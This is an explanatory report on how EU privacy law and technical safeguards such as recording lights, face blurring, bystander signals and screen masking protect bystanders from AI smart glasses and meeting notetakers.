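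Anna has not published anything or fixed a camera to a wall. The EDPB says the exemption covers someone who uses glasses "for personal translation in a private context", but that authorities must interpret it narrowly and judge each case on its circumstances. Anna's purpose is private, but a tram full of strangers is hardly a private context. Luxembourg's data protection authority says that filming passers-by in public is likely to fall under the GDPR.

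Hamburg's authority goes further and reads the three rulings as excluding situations where other people suffer a foreseeable disadvantage, such as being recorded covertly. According to PPC Land, the authority compares a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers to the operator of a body-worn camera, and contrasts both with a grandparent filming a birthday.

### The argument that glasses are like phones

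*Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, an article by the German law firm Noerr, argues the opposite. It argues that the exemption refers to an activity's purpose, not its location, and that someone who captures a holiday memory with glasses has the same purpose as someone who uses a phone. *Ryneš* concerned a fixed camera that filmed one area continuously and indiscriminately, whereas people use wearables occasionally and on the move.

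Noerr would exclude from the exemption targeted or voyeuristic recordings of individuals, as well as indiscriminate filming outside social occasions such as a graduation or a sports match. It responds to the complaint about secrecy by pointing out that an onlooker can't always tell whether someone holding a phone is reading or filming.

Noerr's reading is persuasive for ordinary pictures. If every photograph of a busy square made the photographer a controller, tourists would have to give hundreds of strangers a privacy notice, which nobody expects of them. The EDPB's examples don't rule out this reading either, because the board never says that being in public is enough to end the exemption.

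Other parts of the argument are weaker. CNIL, the French authority, points out that people have to take out a phone and aim it, while glasses film whatever their wearer looks at. Noerr also wants courts to consider what society now accepts as private use. A survey for Bitkom found that 43% of Germans aged 16 or over had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76% did not want others to record them with smart glasses. Bitkom prefers education and better design to bans, so it had little reason to exaggerate the objections.

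Noerr's examples are also mostly pictures that people keep to themselves or share privately. But Anna's glasses send Gita's picture to Meta, which may use it for its own purposes.

### When the wearer and Meta share responsibility

Even if the exemption covers Anna, it does not cover Meta, because the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for private people to process data. According to the EDPB, a company that analyses a picture from the glasses to answer the wearer's question can be a controller for that analysis. It then has its own duties to the people in the picture and cannot transfer those duties to the wearer, as the EDPB stresses in its press release.

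Hamburg's authority treats Anna as a controller too, because she chose to activate the glasses and aim them at the scene. If Meta may also train its AI on the exchange, the authority says the household exemption can no longer apply, because the data has left Anna's private life and serves a purpose of Meta's unrelated to her translation. She and Meta become *joint controllers* of the training data about other people, meaning they share responsibility and each need a lawful basis. Gita could take her request to either.

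The authority supports this with three rulings in which the Court of Justice defined joint control broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), an organisation was jointly responsible with Facebook for the data of visitors to its fan page. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), a religious community was jointly responsible with its members for the notes they took while preaching from door to door, even if the community never saw the notes. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online shop that had added Facebook's "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did afterwards. That limit might help Anna, since she has no influence over how Meta trains a model.

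The users in those cases were organisations. Applying the same rule to individuals would have wide effects. Anna could become a joint controller just by leaving Meta's default training setting unchanged, and so could someone who pastes a friend's email into a chatbot that trains on conversations.

A court could reasonably hold Meta alone responsible for the training instead, since the GDPR expressly allows for a company to have duties while its private customer has none. This would give Gita a defendant with the power to change the product, and Anna would not have to answer for a system she cannot inspect. The advantage of Hamburg's view is that it gives wearers a reason to switch training off.

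In Dmitri's case, the firm is the controller and the notetaker's vendor is normally its processor. Employees who record at work can't count on the household exemption either. A human resources director at a Belgian supermarket chain told Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that staff were secretly filming internal meetings with smart glasses, then publishing the recordings or using them as leverage (*A view from Brussels*).

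### Why consent and legitimate interest usually fail

If Anna is a controller, she needs one of the lawful bases listed in the GDPR. Only consent and legitimate interest are realistic for a private person on a tram.

Gita has to give informed consent before the glasses take the picture. Hamburg's authority found that the recording light is not enough to inform people, so Anna would have to say aloud that she is recording, wear a clear sign or find some other way to make sure Gita understands. She would also have to mention that the picture may go to Meta and, if the setting is on, be used for training, which would make getting consent more work than looking the word up.

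To rely on legitimate interest instead, Anna would have to pass a three-part test:

1. She needs a genuine interest. Understanding a sign qualifies.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. This is doubtful, because a phone held up to the sign would leave out Gita and her letter.
3. Anna's interest must outweigh Gita's rights and reasonable expectations. Gita would not expect a glance from another passenger to send her picture to a technology company.

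Hamburg's authority considers that the balance favours the bystander in most everyday situations unless the wearer takes separate steps to make people aware. Luxembourg's authority is nearly as strict, warning that private people who film on public roads could face "serious difficulties" in showing a valid legal basis.

Hamburg's authority allows for a possible exception for blind and visually impaired wearers. Their interest in finding their way, identifying objects and taking part in social life can outweigh a stranger's interests, though the authority insists on judging each case separately. It adds that a white cane, a guide dog or an armband often makes such wearers recognisable. But Gita can see from a cane only that the wearer is blind, not that a camera is running, so the cane seems a better reason to tolerate recording than evidence that she was notified of it. The wearer's need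 to navigate also does not justify Meta's training on the pictures.

Using bystanders' data to train AI is harder to justify than using it to answer a user's question. Bystanders can't consent to training if they don't know it is happening. Hamburg's data protection authority says legitimate interest doesn't justify it either, because bystanders did not supply the data, have no relationship with Meta and cannot object beforehand. Traces of the data may also stay in the finished model and be hard to remove. A month later, the EDPB reached a similar view, concluding that a legitimate interest in AI training would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*). The board called its statement preliminary, and the statement does not bind any company.

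In a related case in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by registered adults, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest. Hamburg's authority distinguishes that case because those users had chosen to publish their posts, and Meta had informed them and let them opt out. Gita has no Meta account and published nothing. The distinction looks sound, but no higher court has tested it for glasses.

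The firm interviewing Dmitri is in a better position. His consent would be doubtful, because an applicant may fear that he won't get the job if he refuses. But an accurate record of the interview is a plausible legitimate interest, especially if the firm turns off training, deletes the transcript once it has filled the post, and takes notes by hand for anyone who objects.

### The body-camera judgment

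On December 18, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on when a person facing a wearable camera must be informed about it. The case, C-422/24, concerned ticket inspectors who wore body cameras on public transport in Stockholm. The Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner's *Privacy in Bavaria* (2026) lists it among that month's important rulings.

The parties disagreed about which of two articles of the GDPR applied. Article 13 covers data that a controller collects from the person concerned, and requires the controller to inform that person at the time. Article 14 covers data from any other source. It gives the controller up to a month to inform people and exempts controllers when doing so would take disproportionate effort. If a film of a passenger counted as data from another source, the inspectors' employer could have recorded passengers first and informed them later, or perhaps not at all.

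The Court chose Article 13 because the passenger is the source of the data, even if he or she only stands in front of the lens. It accepted that a controller can give the most important facts on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to find.

The judgment does not decide whether a private wearer is a controller. If Anna is one, she can't argue that telling everyone on the tram would be too much trouble. She must let Gita know at the time of filming at least who is filming and why. Inspectors can wear a badge on their uniforms, and their employer can put up signs in the trams. Anna has only the light on her glasses, and Luxembourg's authority says that an indicator light alone does not guarantee compliance with Article 13.

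Hamburg's data protection authority suggests informing people with pictograms or a spoken explanation (Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*). Either might work at a dinner party, but on a tram Anna would have to inform new passengers at every stop. Dmitri's interviewers can meet the same duty in the invitation, by naming the vendor and stating how long the firm will keep the transcript.

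### Rights that depend on finding out

People can ask a controller for a copy of the data it holds about them, ask it to erase that data, object to how it uses the data and complain to a regulator. The controller normally has a month to respond.

These rights could help Dmitri a great deal. He knows the firm made a transcript, so he can request it, including whatever the interviewers said about him after he left the call. Lindsay Waninger, the dismissed environmental scientist in New Jersey, received such a passage only because the software emailed it to her. The firm might withhold parts to protect other people's rights, and it could refuse to erase what it needs to defend itself against a discrimination claim.

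Gita has the same rights against Meta but cannot use them. In CNIL's compendium for the G7 regulators, European authorities point out that people will not ask for their data if they do not know that someone collected it. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, says in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) that bystanders would also have to walk up to the wearer and ask for the footage to be deleted. On a tram, this means confronting a stranger who may deny taking a picture or may not know that the glasses took one.

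Suppose Gita writes to Meta instead. She can't give an account name or the time of a post, and Meta does not store the picture under her name. The GDPR does not oblige a controller to identify people just to answer their requests. A controller that can't identify them may decline to give access or erase data until they supply enough extra information. Gita might have to send Meta a photograph of her face and hope that Meta compares it with everyone else's pictures, which is the kind of face recognition that worries regulators most.

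Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares that it is "really difficult to prove that your data was used for AI training". An objection made afterwards would also come too late for any data Meta had already used.

Another European rule requires companies to get consent before they store or read information on an internet-connected device. Regulators say the rule covers smart glasses, but it protects the device's owner rather than bystanders. Anna may have to click "agree" several times before her glasses work, while nobody has to ask Gita for consent.

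EU governments want to change the GDPR. Soares reports that in October 2026 they agreed on a position that expressly recognises legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. Their position also drops the European Commission's proposed right to object to AI training without giving reasons. Sardeli says this would let companies "continue training without obstacles".

That would change little about objections, because a company can already continue if it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Expressly recognising legitimate interest would probably matter more to Gita, because it would strengthen Meta's answer to Hamburg's authority, although Meta might still have to show that its interest outweighed hers. Neither change is law yet.

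### Who carries the burden in the regulators' guidance?

Most European guidance addresses the wearer. In June 2026, France's CNIL published six good practices. They ask wearers to inform people nearby, switch off functions they no longer need, turn off the glasses wherever they would have to turn off a phone, avoid places where people would not expect the glasses, get consent before using pictures of others, and think before sharing. CNIL also plans to work with other European authorities on the legal and technical questions, but for now French bystanders depend on wearers choosing to follow this advice.

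Norway's authority also tells people to inform others and not to record intimate situations. It advises them to stay alert to other people's glasses too, which leaves bystanders partly responsible for protecting themselves. Roccia writes that France and Norway both "largely put the onus on citizens" and doubts that social pressure will be enough.

Luxembourg's authority places a heavier legal burden on the wearer. Anyone who films passers-by, employees or customers probably has to meet all the GDPR's requirements, including a lawful basis, clear information and limits on storage. The authority also tells wearers to check the settings for AI and cloud storage. This gives Gita more formal rights than French or Norwegian etiquette does, but she still depends on the wearer to respect them.

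The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, with the same exemption for domestic purposes. According to CNIL's compendium, the UK regulator, the ICO, also treats publication as the point where the exemption ends. The ICO's guidance on connected devices is aimed at manufacturers and developers, who must tell users if they intend to improve AI models with users' recordings. That puts more of the burden on the companies that design the product, but the explanation still goes to users.

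The EDPB's statement would help bystanders more, because it says companies that act as controllers should not rely on wearers to inform strangers. The EDPB still asks wearers to tell others explicitly that they are using the glasses. The Dutch authority went further on November 19, 2026. It had looked at six models and recommended that, for the time being, people hold off on buying camera glasses with AI for everyday use. It also urged venue owners to ban the glasses in their house rules.

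National privacy and criminal laws can apply even when the GDPR does not. In France, recording someone's image in a private place without consent can bring a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. Luxembourg punishes the secret recording of images or voices in places closed to the public with up to a year in prison, a fine of up to €5,000 or both. These laws could help a person filmed in the bedroom by their partner's glasses, as reviewers in Nairobi described. They may not help Gita on a tram, although France's Civil Code also protects privacy in public places.

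### Germany's ban on disguised recording devices

A ban on selling a device does not depend on bystanders knowing that someone has recorded them. Section 8 of Germany's Telecommunications and Digital Services Data Protection Act (TDDDG) prohibits communication equipment that looks like an everyday object and is suitable for recording people secretly. Roccia traces the ban to the legacy of the Stasi, the East German secret police, and says the ban covers possession as well as sale.

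The Federal Network Agency can take such devices off the market, as it did in 2017 with My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll that it classified as surveillance equipment. But *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency said it could not currently ban smart glasses because their light shows when they are recording.

HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of digital violence, wants prosecutors to decide otherwise. On August 12, 2026, it announced a criminal complaint to the internet crime unit of the Frankfurt public prosecutor's office. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) names the managers of a Meta subsidiary in Ireland, Ray-Ban and Oakley, as well as the retailers Fielmann, Apollo-Optik, Mister Spex and MediaMarkt. HateAid argues that selling the glasses breaks the TDDDG and is a crime. It wants a ban on the second-generation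 Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer. It would allow such glasses only if people could clearly recognise them, for instance by coloured markings around the cameras, and owners could not easily tamper with the markings.

Hamburg's tests, published a month later, strengthen this argument. The agency's reason for allowing the glasses does not apply when a wearer asks Meta AI a question, because the light on the second-generation glasses then stays off. But the agency could answer that the light comes on for ordinary photos and videos, and a criminal court may hesitate to punish a shop for selling a product that the responsible authority had declined to ban. Köver (2026), writing in August in *Kann man Überwachungsbrillen verbieten?*, expected that the authorities would not stop the glasses for the time being.

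A sales ban would also take the glasses away from blind people who depend on them. The clear markings HateAid demands would avoid this and still give Gita a better chance of noticing the camera.

On September 2, 2026, Hamburg's state parliament called for a narrower measure, a ban on smart glasses on public transport and in swimming pools and saunas. The motion does not itself impose a ban. Its stated reason, according to Euractiv's *Hambourg s'apprête à interdire les lunettes connectées dans les transports en commun*, is that many people have no alternative to public transport. This applies to Gita, who could avoid a restaurant full of camera glasses more easily than her tram to the hospital.

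On November 24, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Ray-Ban for failing to tell buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. According to Soares, the federation also began proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising. The court in the Ray-Ban case may have to consider the dispute between Hamburg's authority and Noerr, because Ray-Ban would have much less to warn buyers about if ordinary private filming is exempt.

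Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, has said that the glasses need safeguards but that she trusts the existing rules.

The first major ruling may come from the Netherlands. On November 26, Dutch groups including the consumer organisation Consumentenbond asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and order changes to those already sold. They also want to bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands, which would protect bystanders there without their having to find out who filmed them. The court expects to rule by December 24, 2026.

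## Do recording lights, notices and technical blocks protect bystanders?

Bystanders can use most of their legal rights only if they know that someone has recorded them. Lights and notices should alert them. Blurring and masking can keep some of their data out of a recording even if they never find out about it.

### What bystanders want and what wearers will offer

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in mainland China about camera glasses. Of these, 293 answered as bystanders and 232 as wearers, although only 23.3% of the wearers had ever used such glasses. Both groups considered the same six situations, including a travel video in the street and a workout video in a gym. Bystanders rated what they would expect a wearer to tell them and do for them, and wearers rated what they would be willing to tell bystanders and do for them.

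Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers thought that a recording light was sufficient. The others complained that it is small, hard to see in bright surroundings, easy to cover and meaningless to people who don't know about it. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers had first shown everyone where the light is and explained how it works, which nobody would do for Gita, the stranger on the tram.

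Sound alerts were the most popular addition among bystanders (71.7%). Wearers slightly preferred to tell people aloud (59.7%), but only 34.5% of bystanders chose that. Bystanders were more interested than wearers in a notification on their own phone. Bystanders seem to prefer a warning that doesn't depend on the wearer remembering to give it.

In all six situations, the two groups differed clearly on two points. Bystanders wanted more control over whether the wearer shares the recording, and they wanted the wearer to ask first, neither of which a brighter recording light would provide. The gap was widest in the gym, where it was about one point on a seven-point scale for sharing.

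Depending on the situation, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would do something about the recording, most often by avoiding the camera. In a work meeting, 35% said they would put up with it, compared with 10–15% elsewhere. The sample was highly educated and was responding to imagined events, so people may react less strongly in practice. *In situ with bystanders of augmented reality glasses* (2014) interviewed 31 people in cafés who had just been near the glasses, and most were indifferent or negative.

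CNIL, France's data protection authority, surveyed 2,128 French adults online in January 2026, and 67% said smart glasses put people's privacy at risk. CNIL considers recording lights insufficient because of their short range. It adds that some uses trigger no light, which Hamburg's tests later confirmed.

For *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024), 15 people, some of them new to camera glasses, kept diaries about wearing them. These wearers also considered the privacy indicators ineffective, and they thought the design hid the technology from people who did not know about it.

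Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025), in *AutoMeet*, let automotive developers at one company try an AI tool that summarises meetings and received 42 survey replies. Most respondents said they would agree to a recording if the company deleted it after processing and used it for nothing else. The most common objection concerned personal or confidential information. A few people feared that recording would discourage open discussion or preserve remarks that nobody meant to be kept.

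The respondents would themselves have benefited from the notes, so their position was closer to Anna's than to her client Carla's. They also agreed only on conditions that a vendor would break by training a model on the meeting.

### How the protections compare

| Protection | Who must act | What it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording light | Manufacturer, then the bystander who notices it | Nothing directly | Very little |
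| Notice on by default | Vendor | Secret recording, if the notice reaches everyone | Awkwardness and more objections |
| Stop button for everyone | Vendor, then any participant | The rest of the recording | Someone may lose a record they need |
| Face blurring by default | Manufacturer | Recognition by face | Battery life, delay and blurred friends |
| Signal from the bystander | Manufacturer and bystander | Recognition by face | Effort and unwanted attention |
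| Masking a screen | Vendor or user | Some private details reaching an AI model | Failed tasks and missing information |
| Venue ban | Venue | Recording in one place | Hardship for people who need the device |

Wang and colleagues also interviewed ten pairs of people about twelve protections. Each pair had a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer. Nobody took part as a bystander, which probably favoured protections that suit wearers.

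For public places, 80% of the interviewees chose a light, mainly because asking everyone on a busy street is impractical. They had in mind a ring around the lens with separate colours for video, AI and livestreaming. This would be better than the light on Meta's glasses, since Gita would at least have a chance of noticing when Anna asks the AI a question.

According to reality.news' *HTC Smart Glasses Privacy Features Protect Wearers Only*, HTC says that its VIVE Eagle glasses store everything locally and that it does not train its models on customers' data. The article argues that these features reassure only the wearer. That is a little harsh, since bystanders also benefit if their pictures never reach a training set. But the features neither tell bystanders about the pictures nor let them refuse to be photographed.

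### Notices and stop buttons in meetings

If Granola's optional chat message were on by default, Carla would see it even if Anna forgot about it. A spoken announcement would also reach Dmitri on his phone. Farid, the contractor, isn't on the call, so no notice given there would reach him.

The drawback of sound alerts is mostly social. Many people in Wang and colleagues' survey wanted them, but one wearer in the interviews called a loud voice during photography "so awkward". Another wearer was sceptical of warnings in general: "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

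One option is to give every participant a button to stop the recording, as Read.ai does. In a survey by Baeuerle and colleagues, developers rated an easy way to start and stop recording as the most important of four privacy features, slightly ahead of automatic removal of personal data.

The button would spare Carla from asking Anna or the host. It might help Anna's colleague Ben less if his manager called the meeting, because pressing it in front of everyone may be as hard as objecting aloud. Anything recorded before the button is pressed would also remain unless the vendor deletes it.

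The button could stop storage and training but leave live captions running, so that a deaf colleague doesn't lose them. Silent tools could also offer the button, for instance through a link in the meeting chat.

### Blurring faces at the moment of capture

Automatic blurring asks nothing of the bystander. Meta already blurs faces before contractors see pictures, but by then the pictures have reached its servers. *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2026) presents SITARA, a prototype that blurs faces on the recording device itself. It works in three stages:

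1. The device finds each face in the video and blurs it. It keeps the original face only in encrypted form, together with an encrypted numerical measurement of the face.
2. The wearer's phone can put an artificial face over the blur so that the video looks more natural.
3. If the wearer wants the real face back, a trusted third party compares the measurement with faces it has on file. If the person it finds agrees, it releases a key that restores their face.

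If Gita did nothing, her face would stay blurred. But the third stage relies on face recognition, so the system needs an outside organisation that can identify the faces it is meant to hide. Gita would have to trust that organisation with a measurement of her face, even if she never wanted to appear in anyone's video.

*Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses*, the SYSNET-LUMS research group's page for its software and data, reports that SITARA had an average recall of 0.953 out of 1 in tests on footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses, compared with 0.974 for EgoBlur, an existing blurring tool. Recall falls when the software misses faces or marks them in the wrong place. With five faces in view, SITARA's recall fell to 0.917. Even a few misses matter, because one clear video frame can be enough to recognise someone.

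The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer, so nobody has shown that it would work inside a pair of glasses. SYSNET-LUMS found that the prototype used 1.68 times as much energy with blurring and encryption as without them, or 2.8 times as much if it also added artificial faces. Energy use rose with the number of faces, and scenes with five faces took almost five times as much energy as scenes with none. Blurring would therefore drain the battery fastest in a crowd, where it would protect the most people. One glasses wearer told Wang and colleagues that a charge lasted for only four ten-minute videos, even without blurring.

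*See Me If You Can* (2026) reports interviews with nine wearers and nine bystanders about SITARA's approach. According to SYSNET-LUMS, the bystanders considered it essential and wanted stronger anonymisation. The wearers valued the safeguards but found the blurred videos limiting and wanted to use the system only in some situations. Switching it off at home with friends seems reasonable, but if wearers could also do so on a tram, Gita's protection would again depend on Anna.

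Even a perfect face filter would leave body shape, clothing and movement visible, and *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that these can identify a person. It proposes covering the whole body. SITARA would also leave the hospital letter on Gita's lap legible.

### Asking bystanders to signal

Blurring everyone also hides people who are happy to appear. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou built BLINDSPOT, which lets bystanders signal to a camera whether to blur their faces. They can swipe a hand across their face, wear a small LED that blinks a coded message, or carry a radio tag. The camera checks that the signal comes from the same place as the face, which makes it harder for someone else to change the setting. The camera itself then blurs or unblurs the face before storing or sending the video.

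They tested BLINDSPOT on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone, with 20 attempts per person in each condition.

| Signal | Accuracy with one person standing in normal light | Accuracy with six people moving | Typical delay for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand swipe | 90–100% up to 3 metres; does not work farther away | 82.5% | 0.2 seconds |
| LED | 85–100% up to 10 metres | 81.7% | 0.6 seconds |
| Radio tag | 85–100% up to 10 metres | 90% | 2 seconds |

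In bright light, the LED's accuracy at 10 metres fell to 65%. The phone could not keep up with more than about eight faces at once.

Two seconds with an unblurred face may be tolerable in a long video, but when Anna asks her glasses to translate a sign, they take a single picture, and Gita's signal would probably arrive too late. Gita would also have to know that a camera was pointing at her before she swiped, so the gesture can protect her only if the recording light alerts her first.

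Every camera would also have to respond to the signal. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou used custom-made LEDs and tags, and they say the lack of a common standard is a significant obstacle to wide use. Someone who wanted to film people against their will could use a camera that doesn't respond to the signal.

Signalling can also draw attention to the person it is meant to protect. If Gita swipes her hand across her face, everyone on the tram can see that she objects to the camera. FacePET, an earlier invention, used infrared lights on the bystander's own glasses to blind cameras. Participants in *A User Study of a Wearable System to Enhance Bystanders’ Facial Privacy* expected it to make people stare, and one feared that it would invite more photographs.

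The radio tag is more discreet, and four of the five people who tried all three of BLINDSPOT's signals liked it best. But the camera recognises a tag by its unique Bluetooth address, links that address to a face and measures where the tag is. Unless the address changed often, shops and other devices could use it to track Gita. Carrying a tag because of worries about surveillance might then make people easier to track than everyone else.

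Several of Wang and colleagues' interviewees objected on principle to gestures. One wearer said they meant "transferring the burden to the victim", since the person who records creates the problem. Phone apps that let bystanders allow or refuse each recording would exclude anyone without a smartphone, and wearers rated them only 2.6 out of 7 for convenience. One wearer imagined having to negotiate with a hundred strangers at a tourist site.

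### Masking a screen before a model sees it

An AI agent that operates a phone can expose people in a similar way to glasses, because it looks at everything on the screen to find one thing. If Anna asks an agent to send Ben a beach photo, it sends a screenshot to a remote model at each step. One screenshot might show Anna's chat list, including a preview of Carla's message about chemotherapy.

*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that would sit between the phone's screen and the remote model. The filter works out what the task requires, identifies the kind of screen and divides the screen into pieces of text and images. It then covers the private pieces that the task does not need and replaces names with placeholders. Ben's entry in the chat list would stay usable, and Carla's preview should disappear.

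The researchers gave an agent 28 tasks in apps where they had planted private facts. They scored how much irrelevant private information someone could infer from the screenshots, counting sensitive facts more heavily, with 1 meaning that everything leaked. In successful runs, CAPED cut the score from 0.766 to 0.268, while replacing only names and other identifying text lowered it only to 0.752. CAPED helped less in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, where the score fell from 0.433 to 0.347, though these apps accounted for only nine tasks.

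CAPED also made the agent less useful. On a separate set of 116 ordinary tasks, the agent completed 55.2% with CAPED and 66.4% without it. A version that covered private material without considering the task leaked almost nothing, but the agent completed only 9 of the 28 privacy tasks with it.

If the current prototype has no rule for an app, it treats the screen as public and shows everything, so bystanders might have no protection in a new messaging app.

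In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) present a filter for assistants that watch a shared screen. It searches the text for patterns typical of passwords, phone numbers and other sensitive details, and removes any matches before they reach the assistant. They tested it on 480 artificial screens of the kind a software developer might share. The filter removed 889 of the 968 planted items that were still readable after text recognition, or 91.8%. Presidio, a Microsoft tool for finding personal data, removed 58.1%.

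PerceptFence's success rate for people's names was only 49.2%, compared with 73.3% for Presidio. Its overall figure therefore reflects how well it protects the user's passwords more than how well it protects bystanders. On types of screen that Negi and Beshane had not used to develop the filter, it also deleted almost a quarter of the words that the assistant needed. The filter has not yet run on a live screen.

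CAPED's approach suits bystanders better, because a message like Carla's contains no telltale pattern. But neither system would hide her message if Anna asked the assistant to answer it. Signal's block on screenshots would hide it, though the block also interferes with screen readers.

Developers can also tell a summariser to omit names and other personal data. Baeuerle et al. did this with their meeting summariser, and a manual check of more than 20 summaries found none. This could help Farid, whom no notice can reach. But the model still received the whole transcript, and colleagues might easily guess which contractor a summary referred to.

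### Detecting glasses and banning them

Camera glasses could warn people nearby by broadcasting a message to their phones when the glasses record. Wang and colleagues discussed this design with their interviewees. It scored 5.05 out of 7 for protection, more than any other kind of warning, but only 3.45 for social acceptability. One participant expected phone manufacturers to block it.

An app could instead detect the wireless signals that glasses exchange with their owner's phone, without the manufacturer's help. It would probably show only that a pair was nearby, not who was wearing it or whether the camera was on. On a busy tram line, Gita might get an alert at every stop and still not know whether anyone had filmed her.

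A ban leaves enforcement to the venue. The interviewees rated glasses that switch off automatically in sensitive places as the most protective option. Researchers and designers gave them 6.8 out of 7 for protection, and wearers gave them 6.0. But satellite positioning doesn't show which floor of a building the glasses are on, so they might keep recording in a changing room or stop working in the café above it.

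Venues can ban the glasses without any new technology. Monopoly Events has banned them from its Comic-Con events, and the Dutch data protection authority wants other venues to do the same. Courts and schools are well placed to enforce a ban because they control who comes in, and many already restrict phones. CNIL's advice to turn glasses off wherever phones must be off would also apply there, but a judge or teacher cannot easily check whether a visitor's glasses are off.

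Staff would also have to recognise the glasses. In a survey by a commercial review site (*2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*, 2026), only 20% of adults were very confident they could do this, and 22% were not at all confident. Guards could learn to spot the common models, but this will get harder as manufacturers make them look more like ordinary glasses.

A swimming pool can ask visitors to leave camera glasses in a locker, but a school can't reasonably ask this of a short-sighted pupil whose only prescription glasses have a camera. The school could instead require a cover over the camera, which Wang and colleagues suggest as a signal people can see and trust. A cover is cheap and needs no battery, but it does not stop the microphones from recording.
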